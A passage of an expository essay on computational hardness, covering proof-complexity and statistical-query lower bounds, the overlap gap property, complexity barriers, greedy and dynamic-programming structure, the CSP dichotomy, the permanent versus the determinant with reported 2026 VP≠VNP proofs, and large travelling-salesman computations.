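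Software can escape the bound too. In 1976, nine years before Haken's theorem, Stephen Cook gave a proof of polynomial length in *extended resolution*, which also allows a proof to define new variables. The trick is to remove one pigeon and one hole at a time:

1. Take away the last pigeon and the last hole.
2. If some other pigeon was sitting in the last hole, move it to the hole that the last pigeon has just left.
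3. Define new variables that describe this new arrangement, and derive from the old conditions that it still breaks no rule.
4. Repeat until two pigeons have to share one hole, which is an obvious contradiction.

Each round takes only polynomially many steps. The difficulty lies in thinking of the definitions, since ordinary resolution can't introduce them.

In *On Tackling the Limits of Resolution in SAT Solving*, Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2017) took another approach, translating the formulas into a problem about satisfying as many conditions as possible. They proved that a solver for this problem can handle the pigeonhole formulas in polynomially many steps. In their experiments, existing solvers of this kind quickly solved formulas that are hard for clause learning.

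### Learning parities from averages

Some lower bounds apply only to algorithms that are restricted in how they get information about their data. In the problem of *learning parities*, someone has secretly picked some of n positions, and the task is to work out which ones. We receive random strings of n bits, each labeled 1 if it has an odd number of 1s in the secret positions and 0 otherwise.

A *statistical-query* algorithm can request averages over the data, such as how often the third bit equals the label, but it cannot see individual examples. Each answer is accurate to within some tolerance τ (tau). Michael Kearns introduced this framework in the 1990s. Many standard learning methods fit it because they adjust a model using averages over large amounts of data.

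For parities, the averages reveal almost nothing. If there are at least two secret positions, the third bit equals the label exactly half the time, whether or not position 3 is one of them. More generally, take any two different choices of secret positions. The labels they produce agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. This leads to a lower bound:

- There are 2ⁿ possible choices of secret positions, and each produces its own labelling of the strings.
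- If a query averages a quantity between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all these labellings add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² of the labellings can therefore move the answer by more than τ.
- For all the others, the algorithm may get the same uninformative answer. So each query may rule out no more than 1/τ² of the 2ⁿ choices.

With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, a query may rule out only a million of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ choices. The algorithm then needs about 10²⁴ queries.

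Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of solving equations by adding and subtracting them, does the same job in about a million steps. It can do so because each example is an equation. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for secret positions and 0 for the others, and count only whether sums are odd or even. Suppose the string 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1, and 111 has label 0:

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

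Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1 (−1 and 1 are both odd). Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the secret positions are 1 and 3. Each step combines two particular examples, which an algorithm that sees only averages can't do.

This works only if the labels are reliable, because adding equations also combines their errors. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the sum of 20 equations is correct only about 50.6% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. But the statistical-query argument gives the same bound with or without wrong labels, so we can't use it to tell which version is hard for other algorithms.

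### Stable algorithms and the overlap gap

In many optimisation problems with random inputs, the known fast algorithms all fall well short of the best solution. *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) gives the example of a club with N members, where any two know each other with probability one half. For large N, the largest group who all know each other has about 2 log₂ N members. A simple algorithm finds a group half that size. Richard Karp challenged others to improve on it in 1976, and by 2021 nobody had. NP-completeness concerns worst-case networks, so it doesn't explain why random ones are hard.

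A newer explanation is based on how the near-optimal solutions are arranged. A problem instance has the *overlap gap property* if any two near-optimal solutions are either very similar or very different, and at least one very different pair exists. This rules out *stable* algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly.

We can see why by replacing a random network's links a few at a time until we have a completely new network. A stable algorithm's answer changes only slightly at each step. But good solutions for the first and last networks have almost nothing in common, so at some point the answer must be about halfway between them. If a suitable version of the gap holds for all the networks along the way, no good solution exists at that distance, so the algorithm must have given a bad answer for at least one of them.

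The gap often begins where known algorithms get stuck. In sparse random networks, for example, fast algorithms find sets of unconnected nodes about half the size of the largest such set, and a version of the gap appears at about that size. Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, write that researchers had come to accept the gap as plausible evidence that a problem is hard for algorithms in general.

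The one known exception was a problem about parity equations, which Gaussian elimination solves. According to Li and Schramm, researchers "mostly shrugged this example off" because of its special algebraic structure. Li and Schramm then found an exception that lacks such structure, the problem of finding the shortest route between two points in a random network.

Two routes that are close to the shortest possible length nearly always share either all of their links or almost none. If they shared half, they would have to split and rejoin, which would create a short loop near one of the endpoints. Random networks have few such loops. So the problem has the gap, and no stable algorithm can solve it reliably.

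Yet it is a standard exercise for first-year students. We mark everything one link away from the start, then everything two links away, and so on until we reach the destination. This method isn't stable, because removing a single link can switch the answer to a completely different route.

Li and Schramm question whether it makes sense to expect stability in these problems at all, since the best solutions change so much when the input changes. They also found that the usual gap arguments rule out only algorithms with an extremely high success rate. In the shortest-route problem, some fairly stable algorithms succeed on nearly all random networks. Later work extended these arguments to algorithms with lower success rates for some problems, including Gamarnik's club.

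The evidence is stronger when a reduction supports it. *Optimal Hardness of Online Algorithms for Large Independent Sets* (2025) describes such a case, the binary perceptron, where the task is to choose weights of +1 or −1 that satisfy many random inequalities. A fast algorithm that got past the gap threshold for this task would also solve the worst cases of a lattice problem that most researchers believe is hard.

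### Lattice methods and the role of noise

A *lattice* is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, finds a fairly short vector in a lattice in polynomial time. It has solved several problems that other evidence suggested were hard, including a noiseless regression problem on which local search was expected to fail because of the overlap gap.

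In *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021), Zadik, Song and colleagues used LLL to find a hidden direction in d-dimensional data. Each data point lies at exactly +1 or −1 along the hidden direction and is random in all other directions. The best earlier polynomial-time method needed about d² points. That seemed to be a real limit because of a proof that *low-degree polynomials* need about as many. Low-degree polynomials are formulas whose terms each combine only a few entries of the data, and on a wide range of statistical problems they do as well as any known fast algorithm.

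LLL needs only d + 1 points. With 1,000 dimensions, that means 1,001 points instead of roughly a million. The idea is that d + 1 points in d dimensions always satisfy some equation

λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂ + … = 0,

where the z's are the points and we can compute the weights λ. The same equation must hold along the hidden direction, where each point is just +1 or −1. So we need to find signs that make the weighted sum zero. LLL can do this by looking for a short vector in a suitable lattice. Once we know the signs, ordinary linear equations give the direction.

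Like Gaussian elimination, this method breaks down if we add a little noise to the data. Researchers could therefore argue that the lower bounds still describe the limits of all fast algorithms on noisy problems. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins made this idea precise as the *low-degree conjecture*. Roughly, the conjecture is that if low-degree polynomials can't tell structured data from pure noise, and the problem is symmetric enough, then no polynomial-time algorithm can do so once we add more noise.

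*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version of the conjecture about somewhat slower algorithms, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the standard version. Mao constructed random networks in which every set of links up to a certain size looks exactly like a set of independent coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials can't detect any structure. This size grows faster than log n. Yet a test can recognise the networks in time proportional to the size of the input, even after we replace a small fixed fraction of the links with fresh coin tosses. The test multiplies entries from part of the network's table of links, then uses Gaussian elimination to look for dependences between the columns. The replacements leave enough columns unchanged for some dependence to survive.

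Mao's networks are artificial, and so are the noisy parity equations in *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026). The low-degree method predicts that solving these equations takes exponential time, but a polynomial-time algorithm exists. For most natural noisy problems, the method's predictions still match the best known algorithms, so they are a reasonable guide to where familiar methods will fail. They are much weaker evidence about the limits of a superintelligent system, which might recognise a hidden algebraic structure that nobody had thought to look for.

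### Why so few bounds cover every algorithm

Claude Shannon showed by counting that almost every yes-or-no function of n bits needs a Boolean circuit with around 2ⁿ/n gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. But his argument doesn't identify any particular hard function. When Aaronson surveyed the field in 2017, nobody had proved that any problem in NP needs circuits of more than linear size. Theorists have found general reasons why the obvious ways of proving such bounds fail.

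One is *relativization*. An *oracle* is an imaginary subroutine that answers every question of some fixed kind in a single step. The diagonal argument behind the time hierarchy theorem runs other programs without looking inside them, so it still works if every program can call the same oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that no argument with this property can settle P versus NP. They described one oracle so powerful that it makes P and NP equal, and another that makes them different. One example of the second kind gives programs access to a long random string, and the problem is to decide whether its first 2ⁿ bits contain n ones in a row. A program can quickly check a claimed position, but it can't find one without reading an exponential number of bits. A proof that P ≠ NP must therefore use some fact about computation that stops being true when we add certain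 oracles.

The other is the *natural-proofs barrier*, which Razborov and Steven Rudich described in the 1990s. Proofs that a function has no small circuit often supply a hardness test that reads a function's complete table of values, runs in time polynomial in the table's size, and correctly certifies a good share of random functions as hard. But cryptographers believe that *pseudorandom functions* exist, which have small circuits but whose tables no test this fast can distinguish from random ones. A hardness test that worked against all small circuits would distinguish them, because it would certify many random functions and no pseudorandom ones. So if pseudorandom functions exist, no proof that supplies such a test can show that a problem needs large circuits. The proof need not mention the test. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) explains that a proof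 counts as natural if anyone can extract such a test from it.

Both barriers apply only to certain kinds of proof, just as some hardness bounds apply only to certain kinds of algorithm. Diagonalization avoids the natural-proofs barrier because it relies on a special property of one function, and some algebraic arguments avoid the relativization barrier. *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (2025) describes a later barrier, *algebrization*, that covers many of those algebraic arguments. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) points out that a natural argument can still be part of a successful proof.

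According to Aaronson, the November 2026 bound for the permanent seems to have avoided the natural-proofs barrier through its final diagonal step. But it covers only circuits that add and multiply, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that these may be much weaker than ordinary circuits. The barriers therefore give us no reason to think that P = NP, or that a superintelligent system couldn't prove that P ≠ NP. They do explain why someone who claims a practical problem is hard for every algorithm will usually have to rely on a conjecture.

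## Deciding whether a problem can be solved without search

A problem that people now solve by search may still have an undiscovered fast algorithm, unless a proven lower bound rules one out. Fast algorithms use some *structure* in the problem, a regularity that lets them rule out huge numbers of candidate answers without checking each one. Most of the fast algorithms in textbooks rely on one of a few kinds of structure.

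### Choices that never need undoing

Suppose four speakers want the same lecture room, at 9:00–12:00, 9:30–10:30, 10:15–11:15 and 11:00–12:30, and we want to fit in as many talks as possible. With four requests we could try every combination, but with 50 there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵.

Instead, we accept the talk that ends first, discard the talks that clash with it, and repeat. Here we accept the 9:30 talk and then the 11:00 talk. This always works because we can replace the first talk in any best timetable with the one that ends earliest overall. The new talk ends no later than the old one, so it can't clash with anything that follows, and the number of talks stays the same. Some best timetable therefore contains the talk that ends first, so accepting it never reduces the number of talks we can fit in.

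An algorithm that commits to one choice after another like this is *greedy*. The simple method for minimum spanning trees is greedy too. It goes through the links from cheapest to most expensive and keeps each one unless it closes a loop, and a similar swapping argument justifies it. Without such an argument, we can't be sure a greedy rule works. Always accepting the talk that starts first, for example, gets us only the 9:00 talk.

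Greedy rules also fail in a simple coin problem. Suppose the coins are worth 1, 3 and 4, and we want to pay 6 with as few as possible. If we always take the largest coin that fits, we pay 4 + 1 + 1, but 3 + 3 uses one fewer coin.

### Subproblems that keep coming back

We can solve the coin problem by working up from small amounts. The last coin in a payment of 6 is worth 1, 3 or 4, so the coins before it add up to 5, 3 or 2. If we already know the fewest coins for each of those amounts, we take the smallest of the three numbers and add one.

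| Amount | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest coins | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

To pay 100, we need a table with 100 entries and at most three comparisons for each. About 4 × 10²⁰ different sequences of coins add up to 100, but they involve only 100 distinct subproblems. Solving each subproblem once and storing the answer is called *dynamic programming*.

Dynamic programming works when earlier choices affect the remaining ones only through a short summary. In the coin problem, the summary is the amount still to pay. In the *travelling salesman problem*, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities, the summary has to include the set of cities already visited, and there are about 2ⁿ such sets. Dynamic programming then takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities that is about 420 million steps, far fewer than the 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips, but the running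 time still grows exponentially with n.

The length of the coin table equals the amount, which grows exponentially with the number of digits in the amount. The problem is NP-hard if the coin values are part of the input, so the table is fast only when the amounts are small.

### Convexity and duality

Suppose a workshop makes x kilos of one paint and y kilos of another. It has 4 units of pigment and 5 of oil. The first paint uses 2 units of pigment and 1 of oil per kilo, and the second uses 1 and 2. We want to make as much paint as possible:

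maximise x + y, subject to 2x + y ≤ 4 and x + 2y ≤ 5 (with x and y at least 0).

Taking x = 1 and y = 2 gives 3 kilos, and we can show that none of the infinitely many other plans gives more. Adding the two constraints gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y can't be more than 3.

Problems like this, in which the goal and the constraints are weighted sums, are *linear programs*. By the *duality theorem*, a short proof of this kind always exists. If the best possible total is 3, then some weighted sum of the constraints shows that the total can't be higher. By contrast, there is no obvious short proof that a 3-SAT formula has no solution when it has none.

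An algorithm also can't get stuck at an inferior plan in a linear program, because any plan that no small step can improve is the best one overall. The set of possible plans is *convex*, which means that every point on the straight line between two plans is also a plan. So if a better plan exists anywhere, a small step towards it improves the total. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

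All this depends on fractions being acceptable. We can write 3-SAT in a similar form, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "x or y or not z" becomes x + y + (1 − z) ≥ 1. If we accept fractions, we can set every variable to ½, which makes the left side of every condition 1½. The linear program therefore always has a solution, so solving it doesn't show whether the formula can be satisfied. If we require whole numbers, the points between two solutions no longer count, so the set of solutions is no longer convex.

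### Cancellation

Gaussian elimination solves parity equations because adding two of them can cancel a variable. To remove y from a list of equations, we pick one that contains y, add it to each of the others that contain y, and set it aside. The list is now one equation shorter, and after at most n rounds no variables are left.

We can try the same thing on a 3-SAT formula, using resolution to combine conditions. But to remove y, we must now combine every condition that contains y with every condition that contains "not y". Ten of each kind can produce up to 100 new conditions, and a new condition can have four items instead of three. The list may grow exponentially as we remove more variables.

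If every condition has only two items, combining two of them never gives a longer one. There are only about 2n² different two-item conditions on n variables, so the list of conditions stays short. This version, *2-SAT*, is therefore in P.

### An exact test for constraint problems

No algorithm can always determine from a problem's description whether the problem is in P. This follows from Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. But mathematicians have found an exact test for one broad class of problems.

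A *constraint satisfaction problem* has a fixed, finite set of values and a fixed, finite list of constraint types. An instance applies constraints of these types to any number of variables, in any arrangement. The task is to decide whether the variables can be given values that satisfy every constraint. Examples include 2-SAT, 3-SAT, and deciding whether a map can be colored with three colors so that no two neighboring countries match.

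In 1978 Thomas Schaefer proved that if each variable can take only two values, every such problem is either in P or NP-complete. The modern test for which case applies is whether combining several solutions one variable at a time, using the same rule for each variable, gives another solution.

For 2-SAT, the rule is to take the majority value of each variable across three solutions. Suppose three solutions all satisfy "x or y". Each makes x or y true, so at least two of them make the same one true, and the majority then makes it true too. In a clause with three variables, each solution can make a different one true. If 100 means that x is true and y and z are false, then 100, 010 and 001 all satisfy "x or y or z", but their majority, 000, does not.

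For parity equations, the rule is to add three solutions variable by variable and keep only whether each sum is odd or even. If x + y is odd in all three solutions, it is odd in their sum too, because three odd numbers add up to an odd number. This rule also fails for "x or y or z". The assignments 110, 101 and 011 satisfy it, but each variable is true in two of them, so their sum is 000, which does not satisfy it.

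Schaefer's theorem requires us to check six rules in total. If the same rule works for every constraint type on the list, the problem is in P. If all six fail, it is NP-complete. All six fail for 3-SAT:

| Rule | Constraints that survive it | 3-SAT condition that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| make every variable false | conditions with at least one "not" | x or y or z: 000 breaks it |
| make every variable true | conditions with at least one item without "not" | not x or not y or not z: 111 breaks it |
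| true if true in both of two solutions | conditions with at most one item without "not" | x or y or z: 100 and 010 give 000 |
| true if true in either of two solutions | conditions with at most one "not" | not x or not y or not z: 100 and 011 give 111 |
| majority of three | conditions with at most two items | x or y or z: 100, 010 and 001 give 000 |
| sum of three, odd or even | parity equations | x or y or z: 110, 101 and 011 give 000 |

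The third row covers rules such as "if a and b, then c", which we can write as "not a or not b or c". To solve a list of these rules, we start with every variable false and make a variable true only when a rule requires it. This is another greedy algorithm that never has to undo a choice.

A small change to a constraint can turn an NP-complete problem into one in P. Suppose every constraint requires exactly one of three variables to be true, so its solutions are 100, 010 and 001. None of the six rules applies, and the problem is NP-complete. If we also accept 111, the constraint becomes "an odd number of the three are true", which is a parity equation, so the problem is in P.

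Combining solutions helps because a short description then determines the whole set of solutions. A set of parity equations on 100 variables may have 2⁹⁹ solutions, but we can produce them all by combining at most 101 of them. When the majority rule works, the values that each pair of variables can take together determine the set, and 100 variables have only 4,950 pairs. If none of the six rules works, we can combine the available constraints to express every 3-SAT condition, so 3-SAT reduces to the problem.

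In 1993 Tomás Feder and Moshe Vardi conjectured that the same split holds for any finite number of values. Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk proved it independently in 2017. Their theorem replaces Schaefer's six rules with one condition. The problem is in P if solutions can be combined, two or more at a time, by a rule that gives the same result whichever position the odd input is in when all the others agree. Otherwise, the problem is NP-complete.

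The majority rule has this property because the majority of 1, 1 and 0 is 1 in any order. Schaefer's other five rules have it too. The property excludes the rule "copy the first solution", which always gives a solution, whether or not the problem can be solved without search.

Map coloring shows how the number of possible values affects a problem's difficulty. With two colors, giving each country the color it has in at least two of three valid colorings produces another valid coloring, so the problem is in P. With three colors, if two neighboring countries are red and blue in one coloring and blue and red in another, a rule that combines the two colorings without regard to their order must give both countries the same color, which is invalid. Rules that combine more colorings fail too, and the problem is NP-complete.

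The theorem itself doesn't assume that P differs from NP, but if the two are equal, the problems on both sides are in P.

It also applies only when the constraints can link the variables in any pattern. If the links form a tree, for example, dynamic programming solves the problem quickly, whatever the types of constraint. A scheduling task that uses an NP-complete set of constraints may therefore still be easy, depending on how real schedules arrange them.

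Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that if P differs from NP, some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete. The problem he constructed is artificial, but factoring may be a natural example. The yes-or-no version of factoring is to decide whether a number N has a divisor between 2 and k. Such a divisor is a short proof of a "yes", and the list of N's prime factors is a short proof of a "no", since a checker can multiply them together, test that each is prime and see that all are larger than k. If this problem were NP-complete, every 3-SAT formula without a solution would also have a short proof that it has none, which most theorists doubt.

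We can translate factoring into 3-SAT by describing multiplication bit by bit with 3-SAT conditions, but this is the wrong direction for showing that factoring is hard. The translation produces only formulas of a particular shape, and those might have a structure that 3-SAT formulas in general lack.

### The determinant and the permanent

Two formulas can look almost the same but differ greatly in how much structure an algorithm can use. For both the *determinant* and the *permanent* of an n-by-n matrix, we pick one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiply the entries together. We do this for every possible set of picks. The permanent is the sum of all the products. The determinant adds the half for which putting the chosen columns in order takes an even number of swaps, and subtracts the other half. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad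 − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

The determinant of a 20-by-20 matrix is a sum of 20! signed products, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, each using one entry from each row and column. At a billion products per second, computing them all would take 77 years. Gaussian elimination finds the determinant with about 2,700 multiplications and divisions. It adds multiples of each row to the rows below it until every entry below the diagonal is zero. Every product except the diagonal one then includes a zero, so the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries.

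This works because adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has determinant 4 − 6 = −2 and permanent 4 + 6 = 10. Subtracting three times the first row from the second gives rows (1, 2) and (0, −2). The determinant is still −2, but the permanent has changed from 10 to −2.

In general, adding t times the first row to the second gives rows (a, b) and (c + ta, d + tb). The two formulas become:

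- determinant: a(d + tb) − b(c + ta) = ad − bc + t(ab − ab) = ad − bc
- permanent: a(d + tb) + b(c + ta) = ad + bc + 2tab

The minus sign makes the extra terms cancel in the determinant. In the permanent they add up, so elimination gives the wrong answer.

As Aaronson points out, the difference disappears in number systems of *characteristic 2*, where 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are then the same, so the permanent equals the determinant. An ordinary computer can therefore quickly find out whether the permanent of a whole-number matrix is odd or even. In the example above, both 10 and −2 are even.

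Other kinds of cancellation help with the permanent, though not nearly as much. Herbert Ryser's 1963 formula first adds up each row and multiplies the sums. For rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), that gives 3 × 7 = 21. This total includes two unwanted products that use the same column twice, 1 × 3 from the first column and 2 × 4 from the second. Subtracting them gives the permanent, 21 − 3 − 8 = 10. For larger matrices, the formula multiplies the row sums within every set of columns, then adds or subtracts each product depending on how many columns are in the set.

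There are 2ⁿ sets of columns, far fewer than n!. For a 20-by-20 matrix, Ryser's formula takes about 20 million multiplications if we go through the sets in an order that changes one column at a time.

| Matrix | Sets of picks (n!) | Determinant, by elimination | Permanent, by Ryser's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | about 2,700 | about 20 million |
| 50 by 50 | 3.0 × 10⁶⁴ | about 42,000 | about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |
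| 100 by 100 | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ | about 333,000 | about 1.3 × 10³² |

Dynamic programming computes the permanent about as efficiently as Ryser's formula. It goes through the rows in order and keeps one running total for each set of columns used so far. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that any method that only adds and multiplies, without subtracting, needs exponentially many steps. To do much better, an algorithm would have to use a kind of cancellation that nobody has found.

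### Finding a matching and counting matchings

If every entry of the matrix is 0 or 1, the permanent counts something. Suppose three people need one job each. Ann can do jobs 1 and 2, Ben can do all three, and Cara can do jobs 2 and 3. We write a 1 for each job that a person can do:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cara | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A *perfect matching* gives every person a different job that they can do. Each perfect matching is a set of picks that contains only 1s, so it adds 1 to the permanent. All other sets of picks add 0. The permanent is therefore the number of perfect matchings, which is 3 in this example. The determinant is −1, because two of the three matchings count with a minus sign. *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (2025) gives the link between the permanent and perfect matchings as one reason why the permanent appears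 so often in computer science.

Finding one perfect matching is easy. Suppose Ann has job 2 and Ben has job 3, so both of Cara's jobs are taken. We look for a chain of moves that frees one. Ann can move to job 1, and Cara then takes job 2. Each successful chain gives one more person a job, and to find one, we check each person-job pair at most once. For 20 people and 20 jobs, that is at most 20 × 400 = 8,000 checks.

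If we can't find a chain, the failed attempt gives us a group of people who can do fewer jobs between them than there are people in the group. This group is a short proof that no perfect matching exists, and linear programs also have short proofs when the answer is "no".

But counting the matchings is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Valiant proved in the 1970s that computing the permanent is this hard even for matrices of 0s and 1s, as Computational Complexity recounts. A polynomial-time algorithm for these permanents would let us count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula in polynomial time, and so tell whether it has one. Therefore no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

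We can use the determinant to test whether a perfect matching exists, but not to count the matchings. If two people can each do either job, the matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). The products for its two matchings cancel, so the determinant is 0. To prevent this, we can replace the 1s with random numbers, such as (3, 5) and (2, 7), which give 21 − 10 = 11. The determinant of the randomised matrix is almost certainly not zero if a perfect matching exists, and must be zero if none exists, because every product then contains a zero.

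### The proofs that VP differs from VNP

Valiant also asked whether one could prove that the permanent is hard for *algebraic circuits* without first settling P versus NP. An algebraic circuit starts from variables and constants, uses only additions and multiplications, and can use each intermediate result any number of times. *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) describes how Valiant defined algebraic counterparts of P and NP for this model.

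*VP* contains the families of polynomials, one for every n, whose degree, number of variables and smallest circuit size all grow at most polynomially with n. The determinants belong to VP. Gaussian elimination doesn't show this because it uses division, which these circuits don't allow, but another method computes determinants using only additions and multiplications, and polynomially many of them.

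*VNP* contains the families that we get by adding up a VP polynomial g over all choices of 0s and 1s for some extra variables:

f(x) = sum of g(x, e) over all strings e of m zeros and ones, where m is polynomial in n.

The string e is like the proof in NP, except that we add up the results for all strings instead of asking whether one of them works. For the permanent, e is a grid of 0s and 1s that marks entries of the matrix. The polynomial g equals the product of the marked entries if the grid marks exactly one entry in each row and column, and 0 otherwise. For a 20-by-20 matrix, the sum covers 2⁴⁰⁰ grids.

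The permanent is complete for VNP except in characteristic 2, much as 3-SAT is complete for NP. If it had polynomial-size circuits, so would every other family in VNP. Valiant conjectured in 1979 that it has no such circuits, which would mean that VP and VNP differ.

For decades, the bounds for unrestricted circuits were weak. One of OpenAI's earlier results was that division-free circuits for the permanent need on the order of n² log log n gates, barely more than the n² entries of the matrix. Much stronger bounds existed for restricted circuits. For example, *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* gives a theorem that polynomial-size circuits can't compute the permanent if their depth (the longest chain of steps from input to output) stays fixed as n grows.

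On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP differ, and OpenAI released another a few hours later. Both come with versions in Lean. They show that an algebraic circuit for the n-by-n permanent needs at least

- 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) gates, in Anthropic's proof
- 2^Ω((log n)^(5/4)) gates, in OpenAI's proof.

Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial. 2^((log n)^(4/3)) equals n^((log n)^(1/3)), and while a polynomial has a fixed exponent, this exponent keeps growing, though very slowly. If the constant hidden in the Ω is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the exponent reaches 2 at n = 256 and 3 only at about n = 134 million.

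The next day, Zhou reports, OpenAI released a stronger bound for the permanent, 2^Ω((log n)²/(log log n)²). The same bound holds for a polynomial that describes round trips through a network, including in characteristic 2, where the permanent is easy to compute.

The best known upper bound for the permanent is still about 2ⁿ. For a 256-by-256 matrix, Ryser's formula takes around 10⁷⁹ multiplications, while the lower bound, with a hidden constant of 1, is 65,536, the number of entries in the matrix. No theorem rules out circuits with about 2^√n gates. For a 400-by-400 matrix, that would be about a million gates, compared with 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰.

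The proofs also settle a question about turning permanents into determinants by changing the signs of entries. For a 2-by-2 matrix, we only need to change one sign, because the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, −b) and (c, d) is ad + bc, which is the permanent of the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d). For a 3-by-3 matrix, no sign changes work. The determinant adds three products and subtracts three others, and each of the nine entries appears in exactly one product of each group. Flipping an entry's sign therefore flips one product in each group, so after any set of flips, the number of products whose sign has changed is even in both groups or odd in both. To get the permanent, we would need to change none of the added products, which is an even number, and all three of the subtracted ones, which is odd.

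We can still write the permanent of any n-by-n matrix as the determinant of a larger matrix. Bruno Grenet's construction uses a matrix with 2ⁿ − 1 rows, so a 3-by-3 permanent becomes a 7-by-7 determinant. The new bounds imply that the number of rows must grow faster than any polynomial in n, because otherwise the polynomial-size circuits for determinants would give polynomial-size circuits for permanents.

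### Why P versus NP is still open

The two proofs show that algebraic circuits can't compute the permanent in polynomial time. Nobody has proved this for ordinary computers, although Quanta Magazine's report on the proofs states the result without that restriction. An algebraic circuit has to produce the permanent as a formula that is correct for all numbers. A computer that counts matchings only has to handle 0s and 1s, and it can compare individual bits and choose its next step based on the result. Computational Complexity notes that we still don't know whether such counting problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

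Even a proof that counting takes more than polynomial time wouldn't settle P versus NP, since counting solutions could be hard even if finding one were easy, as it is for matchings. In the other direction, Peter Bürgisser showed in 2000 that if NP-complete problems need Boolean circuits of more than polynomial size, then VP and VNP differ over finite number systems and, under a further assumption, over the complex numbers. The algebraic statement is therefore the easier one to prove.

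Computational Complexity also gives an example of how much weaker algebraic circuits might be. Suppose we have an algebraic circuit for a polynomial of modest degree. We can test whether the polynomial is zero everywhere by putting in random numbers. A polynomial of degree 20 that isn't zero everywhere gives zero at most 1% of the time if we pick each variable's value at random from 2,000 different numbers, so a few tries are enough to be nearly certain. The corresponding question for Boolean circuits, whether a circuit ever outputs "true", is NP-complete even for very shallow circuits. Random tries don't help much there, because only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs might give "true".

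A superintelligent system can't find polynomial-size algebraic circuits for the permanent, because none exist. Whether it could find an ordinary program that counts perfect matchings in polynomial time is an open question, though such a program would also imply that P = NP.

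## Checking which inputs and how exact an answer the task needs

NP-hardness describes how hard it is to solve every instance of a problem exactly, and most real tasks require less. A delivery company only needs routes for its own stops each morning, and a route 1% longer than the shortest one costs it little. So after learning that a problem is NP-hard, we still have to ask where the task's inputs come from and how much a slightly worse answer would matter.

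### Tours through tens of thousands of stops

The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's statement that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. A program that checks every tour at a billion per second would take about that long, but dynamic programming would take about two seconds.

The mathematician William Cook and three colleagues solved the Korean instance in 2025. The number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The best one takes 178 days to walk, and the team proved that no other order of stops is even a second faster, given the walking times from their mapping software. No one has solved a larger instance on real roads. The record for instances of any kind is slightly larger. According to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, it is a chip-design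 problem that the program Concorde solved in 2005–06.

Finding the Korean tour took much less time than proving that no shorter one exists. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Keld Helsgaun, a member of the team, found the tour within about a day, using a program that improves tours by trial and error. The proof took until March and brought the total to about 44 years of processor time.

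The proof relies on linear programming. Each link between two stops gets a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers at each stop must add up to 2, because a tour enters and leaves every stop once. Every tour satisfies this rule, so the shortest solution to the linear program can't be longer than the shortest tour. At first it may be much shorter. If six stops form two distant clusters of three, the shortest solution is two separate triangles. The solver then requires the numbers on the links leaving the first cluster to add up to at least 2, which is also true of every tour.

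There is one such rule for every subset of the stops, far too many to write down, so Concorde adds only rules that the current solution breaks. When new rules stop helping, it picks a link and splits the problem into tours that use the link and tours that don't. A 2018 proof for 49,687 British pubs needed 557,271 of these subproblems. The Korean proof, for a larger instance, needed only 2,121. The team had spent more time on each subproblem to keep the search small, but they write that they can't tell how much of the improvement was luck.

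Some inputs are still hard. *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2026) constructs sets of points in the plane for which the program must add exponentially many cluster rules before those rules alone are enough. Concorde's running time on these instances also grows exponentially, but no one has reported a bar crawl that resembles them.

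### Industrial formulas and random ones

Solvers for 3-SAT and for linear programs with whole-number variables can also often solve practical problems with tens of thousands of variables and up to millions of constraints, according to Fortnow's *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*. Engineers use these solvers to check circuits and software.

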